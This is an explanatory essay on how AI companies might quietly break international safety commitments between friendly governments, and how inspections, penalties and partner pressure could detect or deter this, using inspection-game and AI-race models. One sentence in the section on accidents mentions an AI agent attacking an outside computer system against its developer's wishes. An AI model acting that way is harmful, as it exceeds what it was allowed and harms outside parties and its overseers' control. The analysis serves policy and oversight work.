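# How companies quietly break AI safety agreements between friendly governments, and how they are caught

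## AI safety commitments between friendly governments, and the companies that carry them out

An AI safety commitment is a promise about how a company will build and release advanced AI models: which dangers it will test for, what it will do when a test goes badly, and how much it will tell governments and the public. Governments have discussed such promises at a series of international summits since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 ministers took up new proposals in the G7 and the G20. Private companies build the models, and most of the leading ones outside China are American. An agreement between friendly governments therefore depends on a few firms, any of which may earn more by quietly doing less than its government promised.

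### From an agreement to a test result

The best-known set of promises is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations initially agreed to them. Nine were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other seven came from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Canada, France and China. In the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

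Governments endorsing a rule like this one need wording loose enough to suit countries with different laws and companies with different products. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the Seoul text. The text leaves each company to decide how bad a risk must be to count as severe, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its government. Two governments can therefore endorse the same text while understanding the rule quite differently, and rereading it won't show them that they disagree.

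The home government, meaning the government with primary legal authority over a company, then has to apply the promise to that company. The other friendly states in the agreement are the partner governments. The Seoul text goes by headquarters alone, so Google DeepMind's home government is the American one even though it does much of its research in London. A home government can legislate or simply ask the company to comply. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already cover parts of the subject.

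Either way, the home government learns mostly what the company reports. Companies that signed up at Seoul may leave out of their public accounts anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the fuller version with trusted actors such as the home government, "as appropriate". The company decides both what to leave out and what is appropriate to share. A partner government has no claim of its own to the fuller version and gets it only if the company or the home government chooses to pass it on.

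The company writes a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing its frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time) and for limiting severe risks. Suppose the framework forbids releasing any model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders can read that rule, but they need test results to tell how close the latest model came to that limit, and the company decides which results to publish.

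At the end of the chain, the staff who run the tests decide how many days to spend drawing out the model's best performance, whether to test the final version or an earlier one, and how to score an answer that is half right. A weak effort produces a low score, which they report upwards as "below threshold". The head of the company may see one line in a slide deck, the home government a summary, and a partner government an assurance that all is well. The partner government can end up misinformed even if nobody in the chain lies. Economists describe such a chain as one of nested principals, in which each party relies on another that knows more about the work.

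### What exists and what governments propose

Of the four main instruments in December 2026, only the Seoul commitments were in operation, and they are not legally binding. None of the four gives a government the right to inspect a company in a partner's territory.

| Instrument | Standing in December 2026 | Legal force | Checks on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | In operation since May 2024 | None; voluntary | No outside inspection; companies describe their own arrangements |
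| Technology Stability Board | Canadian proposal, under discussion in the G7 | Undecided | Would evaluate models before release |
| Manchester Compact | British aim for the G20 in 2027 | Undecided | "Independent experts", with powers still undecided |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force | Would bind the states that ratify it | Each state would set up its own oversight |

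At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It is unclear to whom the companies owe this promise. Britain and South Korea announced it, but neither became a party with a right to complain, and the text includes no inspector or penalty. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks and check whether the company follows its framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by disclosing that. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons.

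The only treaty of the four comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a further wait of at least three months (Council of Europe, 2024). In October it therefore still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one. The waiting period means it cannot be in force in December.

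Even in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would constrain frontier companies only loosely. A state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other private companies, it must "address risks and impacts", but it can do so either through the convention's principles or through other measures. Norway has chosen the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

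The convention also has wide exclusions. It does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. The last exclusion removes much of what a frontier safety agreement would be for, which is to govern how a model is trained and internally tested before anyone outside the company has seen it. Each state must give its own independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and within two years of joining must report to a conference of the parties on what it has done to implement the treaty. The report need not include any company's test results, and if partners doubt it, their remedy is negotiation.

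Canada's proposal would involve an international body much more directly in evaluating AI models. In September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke in favour of a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, then raised the idea with G7 counterparts and described a board that would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to coordinate national financial regulators. Its standards have no legal force, so members put them into effect at home and review one another's progress. A technology board with the same structure could find a fault in a model and still depend on the company's home government to act.

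A day later, Solomon said that Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). The board did not yet exist on 3 December, when Solomon was still pressing for governments to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups ask EU leaders to back the board. The groups also complain that the most demanding duties in Europe's own rules rest on companies' declarations about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on evaluation results and on compute (the computing work used to train or run a model).

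Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and the public should have grounds for confidence that AI does good. The aim about independent experts comes closest to inspection, but the announcement does not say who would appoint them or whether a company could turn them away. For now, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the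 G20 meets in Miami.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is seeking the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. The agreement could therefore exist before Britain has an act of Parliament through which to apply it to companies. The experts would also be checking against an unsettled standard. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

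The G20 also includes China and Russia, so it extends beyond friendly governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the support of both the United States and China. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that the EU is working through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations at once. Of these forums, the G7 best suits an agreement between governments that already trust one another, but even there the plan for a board remained under discussion.

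### Defection, and what resembles it

Firm-level defection is a company's undisclosed departure from a commitment that its government has made or endorsed. It takes three forms. In the simplest, the company breaks a rule, for example by skipping a test it promised to run and reporting that it ran it.

A company can also avoid a rule by moving the activity to where the rule doesn't apply. It might train a model through a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement, or give the risky part of the work to a contractor that made no promise. The company still obeys the letter of the rule wherever it applies. This differs from leakage, in which companies inside the agreement comply and the forbidden conduct moves to other companies outside it. Leakage can ruin an agreement even if no one acts in bad faith.

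A company can also change the promise instead of its conduct. For instance, it may privately decide that a much-improved model is only an update to an old one and so needs no new assessment. Secretly adopting a convenient reading like this is defection. The Seoul text permits a company to weaken a threshold if it announces the change and gives its true reasons, so doing this is not defection, although the company's partners may be no safer than if it had cheated. Secret reinterpretation is probably the hardest form of defection to prove, because loose wording usually supports more than one reading and the company can claim it chose the natural one.

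Accidents are a separate category from defection. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, Uuk reports, including how many had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. If an AI agent attacks an outside computer system against its developer's wishes, that is an accident, perhaps a negligent one. The developer defects if it learns of a failure that it promised to report and then hides it.

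Honest misunderstanding is harder to tell apart from a deliberately convenient reading, since both start from the same vague sentence. A company that misread a rule in good faith will often have written down its interpretation or raised it with the regulator, and will change course once corrected. Honest mistakes should also sometimes work against the company, so good faith is hard to believe if every misreading saves it time or money.

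When a company defects, its home government may have looked and found nothing, or the case may be one of tolerated defection, where the government knows of the defection or chooses not to look for it. The two cases look alike to a partner government abroad, because neither leads to a prosecution or a public finding. The partner can ask whether the home government gave its regulator the staff and legal powers to look, and above all what it did when somebody brought it evidence. Better detection helps if the home government wants to know about defection, but a government that would rather not know will ignore the new evidence, so its partners have to put pressure on the government itself.

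### Why older agreements supply much of the evidence

No AI safety treaty with inspections yet binds a group of friendly states, so there is no record of proven breaches to study. Export controls and anti-bribery law have a similar structure and decades of cases. Under export controls, allied governments agree to keep sensitive goods such as advanced chips from certain countries, and exporters lose sales if they obey. Under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, each member must make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials, even when the bribe would win a contract that brings money home. Neither field matches AI safety closely. A smuggled chip crosses a border and usually leaves paperwork, and a bribe has a recipient who may talk, but a company can skip a safety test without involving anyone outside it. Researchers also still disagree about what an adequate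 safety test is, whereas prosecutors have a settled idea of what a bribe is. There are many thousands of exporters and perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so a detection rate from one field cannot be assumed to hold in the other. Governments may have more reason to enforce AI safety rules against their own companies, because a bribe paid abroad does most of its harm abroad, while a dangerous model could do its worst damage in the country that built it.

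## Models of a company deciding whether to cheat

There are no proven breaches of an AI safety treaty to study, so explanations of why a company would cheat have to rely partly on theory. Game theorists have modelled inspectors and the parties they inspect since the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned studies of disarmament checks (Avenhaus, *Applications of Inspection Games*, 2004). These models reduce the decision to a few quantities and help work out which ones matter and whether each makes cheating more or less likely. Nobody has measured those quantities for AI companies, so most of the numbers below are invented for illustration.

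### The deterrence rule

Suppose a company has promised to test a new model for two months before release, but could secretly stop after two weeks. Let g be the value of the time saved, p the chance of being caught, and F everything the company would lose if caught, including fines, contracts and reputation. The company expects to gain from cheating if g is greater than p times F. The break-even detection probability, at which cheating stops being worthwhile, is g divided by F, or 10% for a gain of 10 and a loss of 100.

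Fines under the EU's AI Act can far exceed the cost of compliance, but they may still be too small to deter a frontier company. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. If a company gained only the saved compliance cost by cheating, a chance of detection just above 1% would be enough for a €35 million fine to deter it. But that maximum applies only to practices the Act bans outright, and the maximums for other breaches are lower. A frontier company's compliance costs are also probably small compared with what it could gain by releasing a model before its rivals. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also argues that high costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to obey the letter of the law while circumventing as much of it as they can.

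The chance of detection depends on how often inspectors check and how reliably they spot faults. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 internal controls each year and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits if the fault persists. A company that skips a test on one model, releases it and moves on to the next may face only the 32% chance, unless it keeps records that a later auditor can read.

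Larger violations are usually easier to detect. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a company that trains its own system on the outputs of a rival's and is more likely to be caught the more it copies. If detection is reliable enough, a finite penalty deters the copying entirely. By the same reasoning, a company under a safety agreement would probably rather shorten many tests by a few days each than skip one.

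### The inspection game

The deterrence rule treats the chance of being caught as a fixed number, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Police officers patrol less if drivers stop speeding, so the chance of being caught depends partly on what drivers do. A model of cheating therefore needs a second player, the inspector.

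In the inspection game, the company chooses whether to comply or violate, and the inspector chooses whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. An inspection costs the inspector c. If the company is violating, the inspection finds the violation with probability d, and finding it is worth B to the inspector. B could include public credit, harm averted, or the fine if the inspector keeps it.

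Neither side can settle on one choice. If the inspector always inspected, and inspected well enough, the company would always comply and the inspections would be wasted money. If the inspector never inspected, the company would always violate and an inspection would become worthwhile. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. Each rate follows from the other side's payoffs:

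- A violation earns the company g, and an inspection then costs it dF on average. If the inspector inspects a share y of the time, the company is indifferent when g = y × dF. The inspection rate is therefore g/(dF).
- An inspection costs c, and earns the inspector dB on average if the company is violating. If the company violates a share x of the time, the inspector is indifferent when c = x × dB. The violation rate is therefore c/(dB).

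If g = 10, F = 100, d = 0.5, c = 1 and B = 20, the inspector inspects 20% of the time and the company violates 10% of the time. The penalty F does not appear in the formula for violations, so doubling it halves the inspection rate but does not change the violation rate. Tsebelis drew this conclusion about penalties in general and gave examples from regulation and international sanctions.

| Values | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Catches per 100 periods |
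|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| F = 200 instead of 100 | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| d = 1 instead of 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| B = 5 instead of 20 | 20% | 40% | 4 |
| B below 2 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Cutting B, the value the inspector places on a catch, from 20 to 5 raises the violation rate from 10% to 40%. If B is below 2, an inspection isn't worthwhile even if the company always cheats, so the inspector never inspects. A home government might value a catch that little if it would rather keep its leading company ahead of foreign rivals.

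The last column shows why enforcement records can be misleading. Doubling the penalty and perfecting the inspections both halve the number of catches, but only better inspections reduce cheating. A company may never be caught because it always complies, or because it always cheats and the inspector never looks. A partner government would therefore learn more from the number and thoroughness of inspections than from the number of prosecutions.

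Even constant inspection won't deter the company if d falls below g/F, which is 10% here. This is a concern for AI safety tests, which have no settled standard. The lack of a standard also makes false alarms likely, and Avenhaus includes these in a version of the game about arms control. A company that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If one in ten inspections of a compliant company wrongly led to the full penalty of 100, the inspector in the example would have to inspect 25% of the time instead of 20% to keep the company indifferent between cheating and complying.

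### Do larger fines really achieve nothing?

The effect of a larger fine on cheating depends on who keeps the money. Avenhaus models ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator collects the fines. A larger fine (F) therefore makes a catch more valuable to the operator (B), and fare-dodging falls. In the model, passengers dodge at a rate equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine. An AI regulator that hands its fines to the treasury does not get this added incentive to inspect.

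Laboratory experiments support only half of the theory's prediction that harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections and no less crime. Rauhut (2009) tested this prediction in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises this line of work and reports that inspections do fall, but that offenders respond to penalties more strongly than the theory predicts. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) attributes this deterrent effect to people's limited ability to think strategically. A company with a legal department may think further ahead than a volunteer in a laboratory, so it may behave more as the theory predicts.

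*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) drops the assumption of perfect reasoning. In its simulations, offenders and inspectors copy peers who did better, and chance plays a part because the groups are finite. High penalties suppress crime, and so do penalties barely above the gain from the crime, while intermediate penalties work least well. But if inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering. Crime that starts below the rate at which inspecting is worthwhile then takes over, because inspectors who find nothing stop inspecting. A new AI inspectorate could follow the same course if it found no breaches in its first years and lost its staff as a result.

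The most important objection to the result that fines don't reduce violations is that it depends on the inspector deciding afresh each time whether to inspect. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) considers an inspector who instead announces a strategy in advance and is bound by it, which the paper calls leadership. Suppose the inspector in the example commits to inspecting 21% of the time. A violation still earns the company 10 but now costs it 10.5 on average, so it complies every time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), building on work by Maschler in 1966, proves more generally that under such a commitment the inspector inspects at essentially the same rate as before, and the inspected party obeys the law as long as inspections remain.

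Larger fines deter cheating again if the government commits to a fixed inspection rate. At a rate of 15%, a penalty of 100 costs a violator 7.5 on average, so the company cheats, while a penalty of 200 costs it 15, so it complies. A government that can't afford many inspections could make up for it with larger fines.

Von Stengel's proof requires an inspector who prefers compliance to catching a violation. An agency that cares only about successful cases would do better to announce a rate of 19%, at which the company always violates, than a rate of 21%, which deters it. Its payoff per period would be about 1.7 at 19% and about −0.2 at 21%. Judging a safety inspectorate by the number of companies it punishes could therefore undermine deterrence.

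The commitment is difficult to keep because once the company complies, each visit costs money and finds nothing, so a finance ministry will be tempted to cut the budget. The promise is more credible if a law or treaty fixes the inspection rate and funds it for several years. India's data protection rules, for instance, require organisations classed as significant to have an independent audit every year. The promise also needs to be checkable. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device that decides in each period whether an inspection takes place. Both sides can verify its odds. Partner governments could count the visits even if they weren't allowed to see the results.

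An inspector should publish how often it will inspect, but keep secret when it will do so and which tests it will look at. In Von Stengel's model, the company can count the inspector's visits, so if the inspector has four visits a year and has used them all by September, the company can safely violate the agreement until January. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) describes a similar problem with published audit plans, in which a developer that knows which statistics the auditor will follow up shifts its effort towards them and leaves the remaining harm where the auditor is least able to see it.

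### What an AI company gains by cheating

The inspection game takes g as given. For an AI company, g depends mainly on the value of being ahead of its rivals, what it would lose by delay, and what it thinks those rivals are doing. Models of AI races help show how these factors interact.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest such models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's "enmity", e, measures how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

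Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Capability is spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Let s be the safety level, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster, and let e be how much a team minds losing. If there are n teams, lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the added risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that this team wins. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety.

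The formula implies that a company has most to gain from cutting corners when its rivals are close behind and losing to them would hurt. Friendly governments can affect this directly, for example by encouraging companies to share discoveries. But Armstrong and colleagues model a single choice, with no regulator and no promise to break, so their model can explain why a company would be tempted to cheat but not whether inspections would restrain it.

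Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the temptation comes from the contest to be first. Three companies choose how much compute to devote to making models more capable during a dangerous period of rapid progress. The period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. At racing speed, each month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a measure of risk that adds up over time, by 0.083. (A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) Impatience and the fact that each company bears only part of the risk it creates would justify giving up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the other nine-tenths.

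Gan set the strength of the contest so that the modelled companies would spend half their compute on research, so that share is not a measurement of real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model does give a useful estimate of how much a company is delayed by doing less research. A company that halves its research share finishes only about four months later, because its total compute keeps growing. That delay matters a great deal if a rival is three months behind, but much less if the nearest rival is a year behind.

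Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so in the model the race continues as fast as before. In the deterrence rule, the accord adds only any embarrassment or lost business from a bad audit to F.

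### The belief that rivals are cheating

A company's expectations about its rivals can determine whether it cheats, even if nothing else changes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a steady pace. Once either firm's capability passes it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low enough, racing is the equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the risk is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. In one worked example where the rival never slows down, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down for a while than by racing.

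In that middle range, a false rumour of cheating could destroy an agreement that both companies would have preferred to keep. Besides catching violators, inspections could reassure each company that the other was complying.

Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product. The longer the lag between progress and release, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival responds. For example, if the safety threshold rises at half of the firms' top speed and the lag is six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of three months' full-speed work over a rival that keeps pace with the threshold. At some intermediate levels of risk, firms hold back only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator placed inside the company, such as the nonprofit METR,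 could shorten it.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about openness. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn each other's capabilities. Their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just makes them skimp more on safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a cheat by speeding up, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption better fits companies that release several models a year. It still makes sense for inspectors to tell partner governments whether a company is complying without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

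The threat of a renewed race can replace a fine as a deterrent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. In its illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race, while a country that cheats alone gets 3.2. If a country finds out in time that the other has cheated, its best response is to start developing again, so the threat is credible. With these payoffs, a country does better to keep the agreement if the chance that its cheating would be detected in time is above about 32%. Companies could threaten one another in the same way, but carrying out the threat would restart the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

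### Models that include regulators and customers

Recent models of AI regulation differ in whether the regulator makes choices. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users decide whether to adopt and monitor AI systems, and developers decide whether to make them safe. The punishment for unsafe development is set in advance, and making it stronger favours safe developers. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) makes regulators players who choose whether to enforce the rules, which is closer to the inspection game. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) recounts an earlier finding from work of this type, that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. A model with a fixed punishment can't show whether anyone would choose to impose it, so it is of little use for studying tolerated defection.

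Customers sometimes reduce the gain from cheating. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs if the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition between them generally raises the supplier's investment in safety. Audits and fines raise it further, but the analysis assumes perfect enforcement. The market incentive also depends on customers being able to judge safety. If they can't, a company that cheats in secret can charge for precautions it never took, which increases the gain from cheating.

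### Managers, staff and the company's interest

All of these models treat the company as a single decision-maker. In practice, the person who decides to cut a test short may receive a large share of the gain and bear little of the penalty. Suppose that cheating would earn a company 10, the penalty is 100 and the chance of being caught is 15%. The expected penalty is 15, which exceeds the gain, so the company should comply. But suppose the product manager would receive a tenth of the gain as a bonus and bear only a fiftieth of the penalty, perhaps because any investigation would come years later. The manager would gain 1 and expect to lose only 0.3. A chance of being caught above 10% is enough to deter the company, but it would have to exceed 50% to deter the manager.

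The staff who run the tests, by contrast, gain little from an early release and may be blamed if they sign a misleading report. A manager can get such a report without asking them to lie, by setting a release date that leaves four days for a ten-day test. The staff can then truthfully report that they found nothing alarming. This also lowers d, because an inspector who searches the company's files will find no instruction to cheat.

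Staff who object also face an inspection game, although they often already know for certain about the shortfall. They may lose a promotion or a job by reporting it, and they will stay silent unless a report is worth more to them than that. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that companies have an incentive to keep misconduct in-house and play it down at first, even if the law requires them to disclose it. They may also have better motives for keeping it in-house at first, such as checking whether an allegation is true.

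Changing the manager's contract could deter cheating more than increasing the company's fine. If the manager in the example had to bear a tenth of the penalty, perhaps by losing past bonuses, the manager's break-even probability would fall from 50% to 10%, the same as the company's. Doubling the company's fine while keeping the manager's share at a fiftieth would lower it only to 25%, so a manager facing a 15% chance of being caught would still cut the test short.

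## Models of a government deciding whether to police its own companies

A company's chance of being caught depends largely on its home government, which has the legal power to demand records, send inspectors and prosecute. Partner governments therefore rely on it for enforcement, but that government also benefits when the company breaks the agreement. It taxes the profits, many of the jobs go to its citizens, and its armed forces may get the strongest models first. In the inspection game, this stake makes catching a violation worth less to the inspector.

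### When looking away pays

The following model is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that N governments have made an agreement and a company in one of them secretly defects. The company gains G, and the added risk costs the group H, spread evenly across the members. The home government receives a share s of the gain and bears H/N of the harm. If it looks away, its partners discover its laxity with probability p and impose a cost R on it, perhaps by restricting trade or sharing less intelligence. If it polices the company, the defection doesn't happen and there is neither gain nor harm. The home government therefore does better to look away when

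sG > H/N + pR

Suppose a company gains G = 10 by breaking the agreement, and its home government receives a share s = 0.4 of that gain. The violation does total harm H = 30, split equally among N = 10 member countries, and the home government loses R = 10 if it is caught ignoring the violation. The government then receives 4 and bears 3 of the harm, so it is better off ignoring the violation unless the probability of being caught, p, exceeds 10%. The total harm to the member countries is three times the company's gain.

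| Values | Home government's gain | Its share of the harm | Chance of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| 20 governments instead of 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 7 governments | 4 | 4.3 | None |
| s = 0.7 (a national champion) | 7 | 3 | 40% |
| R = 2 (partners reluctant to punish) | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| s = 0.7 and R = 2 | 7 | 3 | No chance is high enough |

In this example, a group the size of the G7 would need no outside pressure, because each member bears enough of the harm to police its own company. This assumes that a fixed amount of harm is divided among the members. If each new member is instead an additional victim, the home government still bears 3 however many join, and the size of the group makes no difference. The decision depends on the fraction of the harm that falls at home. With these numbers, a government that bears more than about 13%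 will police its company without outside pressure. A dangerous AI model might well do a larger share of its damage in the country that built it, which is a reason for some optimism. But a government acts on its own estimate of the danger, and one that thinks H is 10 rather than 30 won't police its company unless the chance of discovery exceeds 30%.

The share s can be well above what the government would collect in tax. A government that regards one company as its national champion may value the company's lead for military or diplomatic reasons, and s could then even exceed 1. If s were above 1.3, the government in the example would not be deterred even if discovery were certain.

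Friendship affects R most directly. Partners may not want to damage an alliance over one company's safety tests, and each may hope that another will complain first. Suppose punishing the lax government would cost 5 in lost trade and prevent one more defection, which would cost each of the nine partners 3. A partner that acts alone loses 5 to save 3, so it does nothing. If all nine share the cost, each loses about 0.6 to save 3. Partners therefore have good reason to agree on a joint response before anyone defects. Governments do sometimes give way to pressure from an ally, as Japan and Norway did after the Toshiba case of the 1980s.

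It also matters how many members have a frontier company of their own. If all ten governments in the example have one and all look away, each gains 4 but bears 3 from each of ten defections, for a net loss of 26. They would all be better off policing, although each can still gain 1 by looking away while the others police. Such a group can threaten to relax its rules together if one member cheats. If all the frontier companies are in one country, the partners have no companies to let loose, and they would have to threaten something else, such as access to their markets. With most of the leading companies outside China based in the United States, today's position is closer to this lopsided case. (The model also leaves out leakage to companies outside the agreement, which would reduce what policing achieves.)

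### Governments that can't deliver, and governments that won't

The model treats a government as one decision-maker, but the minister who signs an agreement may not control the legislature, the regulator or the company. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with both foreign counterparts and domestic groups, and an agreement lasts only if both accept it. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a win-set. Ratification in his sense need not involve a vote. It fails if trade unions withhold the cooperation that an austerity programme needs, even if parliament passed every law. By the same definition, a frontier company whose cooperation is voluntary has something close to a veto over its government's promise.

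Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it can't keep its word because ratification failed at home. For example, American negotiators agreed in the 1960s to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports for customs duty, but Congress refused to approve the change. A large enough penalty may stop voluntary defection, but it does much less to prevent involuntary defection, except by making leaders try harder to win support at home or promise less.

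A government can also pass off unwillingness as inability. It might tell its partners that the legislature refused to fund an AI inspectorate when it never asked for the money. Partners may find the excuse hard to check. Putnam reports that negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics, although they came from closely allied countries. Partners can at least check the public record for a bill or a budget request.

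Company lobbying makes both kinds of defection more likely. Groups with a concentrated stake in an agreement tend to have special influence over its ratification. In the numerical example, one company gains 10, while the harm of 30 is spread over the populations of ten countries, most of whom will never hear of the test that the company skipped. A minister may therefore hear far more about the gain than about the harm. Resistance at home can also help a government in negotiations, because it can truthfully say that its industry would never accept stricter wording. Some companies have influence over more than one government. In talks over mining concessions, home and host governments may both privately consult the same multinational. Similarly, an AI company with headquarters in one member state and researchers in another could press both governments for a looser rule.

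Foreign pressure can help a government adopt a policy if somebody inside it already wants what the partners want. At the Bonn summit, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national income, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to end controls on domestic oil prices. The governments kept almost all of their promises, even though Germany and Japan acted long before the United States did and could not have reversed their measures. In each country, a powerful minority had favoured the policy but could not get it adopted without the summit. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, for example, pretended in public to be reluctant but privately wanted the stimulus.

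Putnam expects this sort of persuasion to work better between countries with close relations, and pressure from an adversary to be more likely to cause a backlash. Friendly governments may therefore be less willing to punish each other but better able to persuade each other. An ally's complaint about a skipped safety test could strengthen the officials who had wanted to investigate it. But Bonn is only one episode, and it concerned policies that everyone could observe. When a government quietly neglects to inspect a company, its partners can see much less to complain about.

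### Collusion between the supervisor and the company

Even a government that wants to police its companies must rely on officials to do it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a chain of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent does the work, the supervisor learns something about how well it was done, and the principal has to rely on the supervisor's report. If the supervisor and agent can't make secret deals, the principal can easily solve the problem by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and rewarding or punishing the agent according to the report.

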